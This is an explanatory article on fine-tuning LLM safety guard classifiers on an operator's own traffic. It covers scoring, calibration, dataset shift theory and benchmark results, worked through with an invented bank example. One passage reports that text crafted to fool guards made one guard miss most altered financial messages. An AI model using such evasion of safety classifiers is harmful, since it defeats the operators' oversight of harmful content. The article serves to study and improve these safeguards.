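# How Safety Classifiers Degrade When Fine-Tuned on Local Traffic

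## What is a guard model, and what does an operator change by customizing it?

A guard model is a classifier, usually a small language model, that labels messages to or from an AI system as safe or harmful. An organisation that runs a chatbot or similar service (the operator) uses the guard to check what users type, what its main language model answers, or both. Operators rarely need to train a guard from scratch, because Meta, IBM and others release ready-made ones, called base guards. Some operators fine-tune a base guard by continuing its training on labelled messages from their own service, which produces a customized guard. The customized guard usually does better on the operator's own messages (the local traffic), but it can do worse on harms, writing styles and attacks that the local traffic did not contain. Researchers have measured that loss directly in only a few guard models.

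### What goes in and what comes out

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, in which the guard receives only the user's message, from response classification, in which it receives the message and the main model's reply, and judges the reply. Most guards first classify the content as safe or unsafe, and name a category of harm only if it is unsafe.

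*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes four parts of the input to Meta's first guard model: a numbered list of harm categories with a plain-text description of what is and is not acceptable in each, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

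A guard like this is generative. It produces its verdict the way any language model produces text, by giving every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability and emitting a likely one. The bare verdict hides how close the call was, since an "unsafe" at 51% looks the same as an "unsafe" at 99%. To recover a score, one takes the raw outputs *z* for the two label words and rescales them so that the two probabilities add up to one:

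score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20, and words that are not labels the other 0.20. The score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the total for the two labels, or 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The operator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and flags every message that scores above it.

Conventions for computing a guard's score from its token probabilities differ in small ways that can change the verdict. The model card in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* listing uses the first token's probability directly as the "unsafe" score, which gives 0.60 in the example. With a threshold of 0.7, the message would pass under this convention but be flagged under the other. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) takes the 20 most likely tokens, adds up the probabilities for all variants of "yes" and all variants of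 "no", and then rescales the two totals. The token's position also matters, because according to Hugging Face's *Tutorial* on Llama Guard 3 8B, the first token this guard generates is always whitespace and the useful probability is at the next one. Anyone comparing a base guard with its customized version has to compute both scores the same way, or the result will partly reflect the difference in scoring methods.

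Some guards use a classification head instead of generating a label word. This small output layer turns the model's internal state directly into one number per label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes both a generative version and a "Stream" version, whose head scores each token while the main model is still generating its response.

### The guards in use

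Four families recur in the research on this subject. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Guard | Developer | Sizes | Labels | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Meta | 1, 8 and 11 (version 3); 12 (version 4) | safe, unsafe | 8 (version 3, 8B) |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2 and 8 (version 3.0); 8 (versions 3.3 and 4.1) | yes, no | English (version 3.3) |
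| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 and 8 | safe, controversial, unsafe | 119 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 | yes, no | 12 |

Shieldstral is the newest design of the four. Its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), frames every moderation task as one yes-or-no question, written by the operator, about one piece of content. Granite Guardian similarly accepts custom risk definitions. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3 and suggests using it to monitor a customer-facing chatbot.

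Guard models are small compared with the assistants they monitor, but they are slow without a graphics processor. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards take on the order of seconds per message without one. It puts their size at 1 to 9 billion parameters, although Llama Guard 4 and the smallest Qwen3Guard fall outside that range.

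### A bank's support assistant, and the measures

The arithmetic throughout uses an invented example. A bank's support assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful (the prevalence). The bank's base guard flags 90% of the harmful messages and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

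Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that it flags, 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 900 of 2,880, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the flagged messages are therefore safe, even though the guard has high recall and a low false positive rate.

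Precision is low because only 1% of the messages are harmful. If 10% were harmful and the guard's two rates stayed the same, it would catch 9,000 harmful messages and raise 1,800 false alarms, for a precision of 83%. Published precision figures are therefore a poor guide to precision on traffic with a different prevalence. Padhi and colleagues report a recall of 0.735 and a precision of 0.781 for the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0 on their pooled benchmarks, where about 41% of the items are harmful by their own item counts. Those figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 14%. At the bank's prevalence of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 5%. Some of the benchmarks contain safe items written to look dangerous, so ordinary customers would probably trigger fewer false alarms, but the bank's 2% false positive rate is still somewhat optimistic.

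Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.46 for the bank. F1 depends on prevalence, because precision does, and on the threshold.

AUC does not depend on either. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A guard that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. AUC's weakness is that it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a third of the bank's customers. Padhi and colleagues therefore also compute recall at fixed false positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

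Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A guard is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. (Confidence here belongs to the predicted label, so a message with an "unsafe" score of 0.1 is a "safe" prediction with confidence 0.9.) The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *N* predictions into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size *n*:

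ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Say a guard makes 1,000 predictions. In 800 of them its average confidence is 0.97 and it is right 90% of the time, a gap of 0.07. In the other 200 its average confidence is 0.70 and it is right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.076, or 7.6%. Liu and colleagues tested nine real base guards on 12 benchmarks, and even the best had a higher average ECE than this, 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, mostly because the guards were too confident.

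When unsafe messages are rare, a guard can have a low ECE and still miss most of them. A guard that labeled all of the bank's messages safe, with a confidence of exactly 0.99, would be right 99% of the time, so its ECE would be zero even though its recall was also zero.

### Why operators customize

The bank's first reason to change the guard is its 1,980 false alarms. Each one blocks a customer or is sent to an employee. The staff who review flagged messages see all of these false alarms but none of the 100 misses, because those were never flagged. IBM's *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) lists over-refusal among the pitfalls of relying on a model's default safety, along with organisations' lack of control over the principles behind it.

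Specialist vocabulary causes some false alarms. Padhi and colleagues give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt, but a bank's customers often ask about forgotten PINs, stolen cards and frozen accounts. A guard trained on little banking text may classify a victim's report of fraud as a request for help committing it.

With house rules, the guard may already interpret a message correctly, but the operator wants it classified differently. The Shieldstral report notes that the same text can be appropriate on a cybersecurity research tool and deeply harmful on a mental health support platform. The bank might want to block personalised investment advice, which no general list of harms would include.

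Operators whose traffic isn't in English also have good reason to doubt the default model. According to IBM's documentation, Granite Guardian's developers trained and tested it only on English. Hugging Face's post introducing Llama Guard 4 reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% in English, compared with 43% and 3% in other languages. The lower false positive rate does little to make up for the harmful content the model misses.

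Cost can also lead an operator to customize a guard, though delay and hardware are harder limits than price. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists a price of 0.484 dollars per million input tokens for a hosted copy of that guard. If each of the bank's 100,000 messages took 500 tokens with the policy text included, checking them all would cost about 24 dollars. For uses with tight limits on cost, latency or throughput, IBM points to a 38-million-parameter model that recognises hate, abuse and profanity. An operator who needs a guard that small may hope that local training will make up for what it lacks.

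### Four ways to customize

The easiest change is to move the threshold. If the bank raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, the guard flags fewer messages, and its false positive rate and recall each fall or stay the same. The model's weights and its ranking of messages don't change, so the AUC doesn't either. An operator can undo the change immediately. However, the operator needs the guard's score to do this, so it isn't possible with software that passes on only the word "safe" or "unsafe".

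Qwen3Guard offers a coarse version of the same control. Its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. With the 8-billion-parameter model, switching from strict to loose raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, which has its own definition of harm. The right threshold therefore depends on the policy and the stream of messages.

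The second way is to rewrite the policy text that the guard receives with each message. The bank could delete a category, add one on investment advice, or describe what a legitimate question about PINs looks like. This works only if the guard has been trained to follow the policy text, as Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to do. In some training examples, they deleted random categories that the message did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe", so the same message was unsafe under one policy and safe under another. Shieldstral takes this approach further, and its developers promote it as needing no retraining for a new policy, though how faithfully guards follow an unfamiliar policy has to be tested.

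The operator can also customize a guard through training. The lighter form adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the operator trains while the original weights stay frozen. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter adds two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers between them, under 1% as many. IBM publishes adapters for Granite Guardian, and Cloudflare lists LoRA support for its hosted Llama Guard 3. Alternatively, the operator can leave the rest of the model unchanged and train a new output layer on its internal state. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a related approach, in which small probes use a guard's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the operator's policy. On two datasets, this brought the verdicts of all three guards tested closer to that policy without retraining the guards.

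The original weights stay frozen when an operator trains an adapter, so removing the adapter restores the base guard exactly. But while the adapter is active, it changes how the guard processes every message, including messages about harms that don't appear in the local data. A new output layer is also limited, because it can assign only the labels that the operator gave it.

Finally, the operator can retrain all the weights. Meta made Llama Guard this way, training a 7-billion-parameter language model for 500 steps on eight graphics processors, with three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. A bank with ten thousand labelled messages could match that scale. Later guards used far more data, about 1.19 million samples for the generative Qwen3Guard and 54.1 million for Shieldstral. But even a dataset assembled for safety can contain few examples of some harms. Only 89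 of Llama Guard's 13,997 prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, and a bank's log might contain none.

The mix of labels matters as well as the topics. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples relative to an even split, and the resulting model reclassified some borderline test items from unsafe to safe. (The team's report later describes the opposite effect for its strict and loose training mixes, which looks like a mistake.) The bank's traffic is 99% safe, so if the bank fine-tunes on a plain sample of it, it may unintentionally make the guard more permissive across all topics.

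## How does local traffic differ from the data the guard was trained on?

The bank's messages include a larger share of safe ones than a guard's original training data. They are also mostly about cards and transfers, and the bank has its own rules about what its assistant may discuss. Each of these differences causes errors in its own way, so correcting for one may not help with another, or may make it worse. Nearly all the theory about these differences, and most of the experiments, come from work on classifiers other than guards.

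The differences matter both before and after the bank fine-tunes the guard. Researchers call the data a classifier learns from the "source" and the data it then has to classify the "target". For the base guard, the developer's data is the source and the bank's traffic is the target. After fine-tuning, the bank's traffic becomes the source, and the target is everything the guard may still encounter, including harms no customer has mentioned yet.

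### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* be a message and *y* its correct label, harmful or safe. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that the next message is x and has label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The top line multiplies how common a message is by the probability that such a message is harmful (or safe). The bottom line multiplies the prevalence of harmful (or safe) messages by how common the message is among them. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define each type of shift as a change in one factor while the other factor in the same line stays fixed.

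| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Most messages concern cards and transfers, but a request for bomb-making instructions is as harmful as it ever was |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | 1% of messages are harmful instead of half, with the same mix of harms |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | The bank blocks personalised investment advice, which the developer's policy allows |

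The names for these shifts vary between papers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift", and they found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other. They also choose how to factor the joint distribution based on cause and effect. They start from P(y) for diagnosis, because a disease causes its symptoms, and from P(x) when the features determine the label.

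Moderation fits both descriptions, because an annotator derives the label from the text, while a fraudster's intention comes before the text. The distinction doesn't matter for a message that is plainly harmful whoever sends it. But if a message is ambiguous, such as a question about getting into an account without the PIN, the probability of harm depends on who sends it, so it rises when more of the senders are thieves.

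### Reweighting the messages

If only the mix of messages has changed, old labelled data can still show how well a guard will do on the new mix. Write ℓ(x) for the guard's average loss on message x, for example its error rate. The labels have not changed, so ℓ(x) is the same in the source S and the target T, and

target loss = Σ P_T(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P_S(x) × [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] × ℓ(x)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. Someone with labelled source data can multiply each example's loss by its weight and average the results to estimate the target loss or train the guard to minimise it.

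Suppose 2% of the developer's data and 80% of the bank's traffic concern banking. Banking examples then get a weight of 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, and all others get 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2. If the guard is wrong on 15% of banking messages and 4% of the rest, its error rate is 4.2% on the developer's mix and 12.8% on the bank's.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when weighting the training examples helps. If the model is too simple to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs, then with plenty of data the best weight is the ratio of an input's probability density in the target data to its density in the training data. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and weighting shifts them to inputs that are rare in the target data. If the model can represent the true relationship, unweighted training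 is already optimal. Weighting therefore probably matters more for an operator who trains only a new output layer than for one who retrains billions of parameters.

Neither result helps with a kind of message that the source lacks. Suppose the bank wants to know how its customized guard would handle a message about self-harm, but its log contains none. The weight for such messages is their share of the target divided by their share of the log, which is zero. If the log held one such message among 100,000, and the target share were 0.5%, that message would get a weight of 500, and the estimate for self-harm would rest on it alone. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state formally, in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, that the source density must stay above some positive number wherever the target has any messages. The smaller that number is, the noisier the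 estimate, and if no such number exists, the method does not apply without modification.

Weighting in the opposite direction fails less visibly. If the bank reweights the developer's data to match its own traffic, each self-harm example gets a weight equal to the topic's share of the bank's traffic divided by its share of the developer's data. Self-harm never comes up in the bank's traffic, so that weight is zero. The calculation runs without an error and removes those examples from training. The method is working correctly, since it minimises errors on the bank's traffic.

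Johansson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small geometric example that also applies to the bank. If every harmful message in a log mentions another person's account and every safe message mentions only the customer's own, a guard could learn to flag either requests for help with harm or any mention of someone else's account. Both rules classify every message in the log correctly. But the account rule is always wrong on messages that break this pattern. It passes a question about methods of suicide, for example, and flags one about sending a birthday present to a niece. No one can tell from the log, however long it is, which rule the guard has learned.

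### A bound on the error elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do outside its source. For any guard *h* in the class *H* of guards that the training could produce,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the guard's error rates on the target and the source. The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two guards disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of guards in *H*. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single guard in *H* can achieve. (When one estimates d from samples, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

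The proof compares h with the guard h* that achieves λ. h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

For a customized guard, the divergence is usually the problem. Suppose two possible guards treat all banking messages identically, but only one flags self-harm. They never disagree on the bank's traffic. If 10% of the wider target is about self-harm, they disagree on 10% of it, so ½ d is at least 0.10. With a 1% error rate on local traffic, the upper bound on error on the wider target is then at least 11%, even if λ is zero.

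Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell source messages from target messages. The better it does, the further apart the two sets are. If it misclassifies 5% of each set, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8. The divergence in the bound is at least as large as the simpler version, provided that one of the possible guards flags nothing. Half of 1.8 is 0.9, so the bound would allow an error rate of over 90%. Banking questions are easy to tell from the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, so values like this are plausible for real guards. The guard may still work on other prompts, but with a bound this loose, good local results give no mathematical assurance that it will.

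Concept shift increases λ. If the bank labels a request for investment advice harmful and the developer labels it safe, no guard that sees only the message can match both labels. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a new user adopting a spam filter trained by a group of other users. They expect adaptation to help because people mostly agree on what spam is. Operators, however, often customize a guard because they disagree with its developer about what is harmful.

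A small divergence does not guarantee low error on the target either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case with pure covariate shift and a small divergence in which the best classifier for the source fails completely on the target, because λ is large. An operator cannot calculate λ without labels from both the source and the target. The survey also covers a proof that, in some problems, no amount of labelled source data makes up for the lack of a sample of the target's messages. For the bank, a log ten times as long would not replace examples of the messages the log leaves out.

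### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Random samples of real traffic contain few harmful messages, so people who build datasets often collect harmful ones separately. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes both kinds of data in its benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky. The benchmark has 1,000 posts drawn at random from the full stream and another 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, balanced across nine categories. A guard trained on the labelled set would learn to expect harm much more often than one trained on the random set.

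The correct score for a message can be much lower when harmful messages are rarer. Suppose the question about getting into an account without a PIN makes up 0.9% of harmful messages and 0.1% of safe ones. In a balanced training set of 50,000 harmful and 50,000 safe messages, it appears 450 times as a harmful message and 50 times as a safe one, so a well-calibrated guard scores it 450 / 500 = 0.90. In the bank's 100,000 messages, 9 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 99 of the 99,000 safe ones ask this question, so the correct score there is 9 / 108, or about 0.08.

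Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general correction from Bayes' rule. Let π be the training prevalence, π′ the new one and s the guard's score. By Bayes' rule, P(x | harmful) equals s × P(x) / π in the training data and s′ × P′(x) / π′ in the new data, where P(x) and P′(x) are how common the message is in each. Under label shift the two are equal, so s′ is proportional to s × π′/π. The same argument for safe messages gives (1 − s) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π). Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives

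s′ = s(π′/π) / [ s(π′/π) + (1 − s)(1 − π′)/(1 − π) ]

With s = 0.90, π = 0.5 and π′ = 0.01, the corrected score is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198) = 0.083, which matches the count. The correction keeps the messages in the same order, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. A message at the bank needs an original score of 0.99 to reach a corrected score of 0.5.

Fine-tuning on a plain sample of the bank's traffic corrects the guard's scores in a similar way. The PIN question's score drops to about 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer catches it. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, when 99 of the 108 people asking are customers who have forgotten their PINs. But if a gang of fraudsters arrives and prevalence rises, the scores will be too low, because they are based on traffic in which nearly everyone was harmless.

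One experiment on a guard model weakly supports this. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B for the Taiwanese telephone company Chunghwa Telecom. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, and another on a balanced set. The version trained on mostly safe data had 94.0% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate, compared with 96.2% and 0.9% for the balanced version. The test set had only 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones, so the first version missed about three more unsafe prompts and raised about four fewer false alarms. The balanced set was also about a seventh of the size of the other training set, which could account for some of the difference.

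The operator often does not know the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's scores. They start from the training prevalence, correct every score, take the average corrected score as the new prevalence, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test set, the network's accuracy was 90.1% without correction, 93.6% with the estimated prevalence and 94.0% with the true one.

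The method estimated a prevalence of 14.7% when the true figure was 10%, an error toward the training prevalence. That reduced accuracy only slightly, but an error of several percentage points would make the method useless for a bank where 1% of messages are harmful. The method also needs reasonably accurate scores, and Liu and colleagues found base guards to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not correct for prevalence.

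### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator whose software passes on only "safe" or "unsafe" can still estimate prevalence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a hospital whose pneumonia detector normally flags 0.1% of patients and suddenly flags 5%. They ask what the true rate of pneumonia is now. Their method treats the classifier as a black box, which may be biased or badly calibrated, and needs only its error rates on labelled data from before the shift. (After submitting the paper they learned that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.)

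With two classes the derivation is short. A guard's verdict depends only on the text. Under label shift, harmful messages look the way they did before, and so do safe ones, so recall and the false positive rate do not change. Every flagged message is either a harmful one that the guard caught or a safe one that it flagged by mistake, so

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

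and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The bank's guard flags 2.88% of messages. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the estimated share of harmful messages is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%, which matches the true share. The formula is undefined only if recall equals the false positive rate, in which case the guard is no better than chance.

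Now suppose that fraudsters change their wording and recall falls to 60%. The guard flags 600 harmful messages and the same 1,980 safe ones, so the flag rate drops to 2.58%. The bank still believes recall is 90%, so it estimates the harmful share of traffic as (0.0258 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.66% and would report that harmful traffic had fallen by a third. In fact, fraudsters are sending as many harmful messages as before, and the number getting through has risen from 100 to 400.

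The flag rate cannot separate these two explanations, because 1% prevalence with 60% recall and 0.66% prevalence with 90% recall both produce a flag rate of 2.58%. More unlabelled traffic would not settle it either. Tasche (2023) describes the general problem as ill-posed because, if the shift can take any form, different combinations of messages and labels fit the same unlabelled data perfectly. An analyst has to assume something about the shift, usually that it is pure label shift or pure covariate shift, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

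When prevalence is low, the estimate is also very sensitive to the false positive rate. If customization halves the bank's false positive rate to 1% and leaves recall at 90%, the flag rate becomes 1.89%. Putting the base guard's rates into the formula then gives a prevalence of −0.13%. A negative prevalence is obviously wrong, but a smaller change in the false positive rate would give a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

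In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) respond to this kind of ambiguity by monitoring four things in a toxicity classifier: changes in wording, changes in the classifier's uncertainty, changes in its flag rate, and the share of all messages that are toxic and missed. At the bank, that share would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. Calculating it requires correct labels, which their test datasets had. For live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews.

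### What reweighting repaired in an experiment

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how much is lost by making such corrections. They studied selective prediction, in which a classifier acts only when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it acts on, and its precision here is the share of those cases it gets right. They set thresholds so that a statistical test on labelled data could certify a precision of at least 90%, and then changed the data.

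The classifiers in these shift experiments sorted requests to a digital assistant by intent and were not guards. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the known intents. Each of five trained models went through 30 repetitions.

Priye and colleagues created label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests from the 6.25% in their evaluation data. At 30%, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true ratios brought it back to 93.5%, but the classifier then abstained on more than half of the requests (45.5% coverage). When they had to estimate the ratios, as an operator would, precision was 86.7%, short of the target, and coverage was 68.7%.

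To simulate the other kind of shift, the researchers left the requests unchanged and turned some of the classifiers' confident, correct answers into errors. This resembles a concept shift, in which a guard keeps applying an outdated rule. Importance weights cannot correct for this because the mix of inputs has not changed, so every weight equals one. At 5% severity, new labels and new thresholds restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no threshold could be certified in any repetition, and the classifiers abstained on every request.

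Monitoring was slow to detect shifts. Priye and colleagues labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for a change at 40 points. The monitor detected only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5% within 2,000 probes.

The exact figures probably won't hold for guards. Priye and colleagues also tested a comment moderation classifier without these shifts and certified 97% coverage at the same precision target, so a moderation system may start with higher coverage. But the formula implies that importance weights are useless for any classifier when only the labels change.

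### Why customization mixes all three

TWGuard shows these shifts occurring together. Chu and colleagues found that about 69% of the unsafe prompts the base guard missed used a question format from Taiwanese internet slang, in which a casual query contains an insult or a harmful request. Other missed prompts contained Taiwanese Hokkien words written phonetically in Chinese characters. Such messages are rare in common Chinese training data, so this is covariate shift.

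Prevalence differed too, though it is hard to say by how much. Chu and colleagues generated almost half of their unsafe prompts with a language model and took most of the others from a bulletin board, so their 7.18% unsafe rate may not reflect natural traffic, as they say it does. Their chatbot log is the closest thing to an operator's traffic. They started with 21,012 distinct prompts from it, and annotators checked the 930 that automatic filters picked out. The annotators found 48 unsafe prompts, or 0.2% of the distinct prompts, not counting any the filters missed.

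The correct labels for some prompts also changed. Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, even though people in both places speak Mandarin. Their annotators also marked some sensitive prompts as safe because they thought the main model could handle them better than a filter. They may have done this with a request to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which they labelled safe but Qwen3Guard flagged in strict mode. A bank that adds a rule on investment advice also changes which labels are correct, but does so deliberately.

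Shifts that change both factors at once are not rare in customization, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues set them aside as rarer than the pure kinds and "impossible to solve". An operator with different users, prevalence and rules has all three shifts from the first day, and each correction relies on the others being absent.

At the bank, importance weighting would multiply the weight of the developer's banking examples by 40. Some of those examples are requests for investment advice that the developer labelled safe, so the weighting would reinforce the guard's mistake of treating such requests as safe. The prevalence correction assumes that harmful messages are similar everywhere, but the bank's are mostly about fraud, and a guard's recall on fraud may be very different from its recall on a benchmark's mix of harms.

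New labels from local traffic avoid much of this problem, because the operator can train on the shifted data directly without working out the effects of each shift. But the labels have gaps, since staff mostly label what the base guard flagged. Using hospital records, Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, found that estimates of a model's error were more accurate when they corrected for both covariate shift and selective labelling than when they corrected for only one. And if none of the bank's ten thousand labelled messages is about self-harm, the bank cannot use them to test whether the customized guard still catches it.

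## What does customization gain, and what have operators reported?

Customization can greatly improve a classifier's performance on an operator's own messages. In an experiment on 15 Reddit communities, training on 8,000 comments from each raised a small language model's average recall from 27% to 78%. OpenAI's moderation classifier was poor at finding self-harm in the company's own traffic until its developers trained it on some of that traffic. Most of the evidence comes from chat models and moderation classifiers, and only one of the training experiments below started from a guard model.

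### Base guards on specialist topics

Some base guards do badly outside general conversation. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including platform rules and government regulations. For each rule, they had language models with weak safety training write messages that broke it, and then produced harmless messages on the same topics. Half of the messages are harmful, and the safe half is deliberately hard to tell apart from the harmful half.

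In finance, the bank's domain, the results range from very good to zero.

| Guard | F1 | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 90.4% | 86.0% | 4% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.5% | 77.1% | 1% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 64.1% | 53.0% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5% | 60.6% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 49.6% | 49.0% | 49% |
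| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | 0% | not calculable |
| OpenAI's text moderation service | 0% | 0% | not calculable |

The false positive rates in the last column can be calculated from F1 and recall because half of the messages are harmful. If F is the F1 score and R is recall, precision is P = F × R / (2R − F), and the false positive rate is R × (1 − P) / P. For Llama Guard 4, P is 0.585 × 0.606 / (1.212 − 0.585) = 0.565, so the false positive rate is 0.606 × 0.435 / 0.565 = 0.47. The calculated rates are only approximate if Kang and colleagues averaged F1 over categories of harm.

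Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance, flagging about half of the harmful messages and about half of the safe ones. It may have reacted more to the financial topic than to the sender's intent. The two services that scored zero probably did so because they weren't designed to detect fraud. When Inan and colleagues described them in 2023, both had categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but not for fraud.

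A bank that used Llama Guard 4 could therefore gain 25 percentage points of recall on this test, and avoid most of its false alarms, by switching to Granite Guardian without training anything. Switching helps less in other domains. In code generation, none of the 19 guards had a recall above 56%. On social media, the guards' average precision was 70%, but their average recall was 48%.

Both high and low F1 scores on a balanced test can mislead. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was probably flagging messages almost at random, since its recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain and its implied precision in finance was 49%. Flagging at random gives an F1 of about 0.5 when half of the messages are harmful. The model's average F1 was 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Kang and colleagues conclude partly from this difference that larger guards are not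 always better.

Two guards with similar F1 scores in the operator's domain can also differ greatly under attack. In finance, WildGuard scored 86.5% and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 85.0%. Kang and colleagues then took harmful messages that both guards had caught and added text designed to fool the guards. WildGuard missed 3.6% of the altered financial messages, and Granite Guardian missed 84.2%.

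Newer guards may reduce the need for customization, though more for some harms than others. On 23 categories of harm from Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. Kang and colleagues warn of "risk forgetting", but Meta changed the underlying language model as well as the training data, so the drop may have another cause.

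### What a few thousand labels can do

The experiment that did start from a guard model is also one of the oldest. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training examples in ToxicChat, the dataset of real chatbot queries. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the guard catches more harmful messages. A perfect guard scores 1. A guard that assigns scores at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful messages in the dataset, so figures from different datasets are hard to compare.

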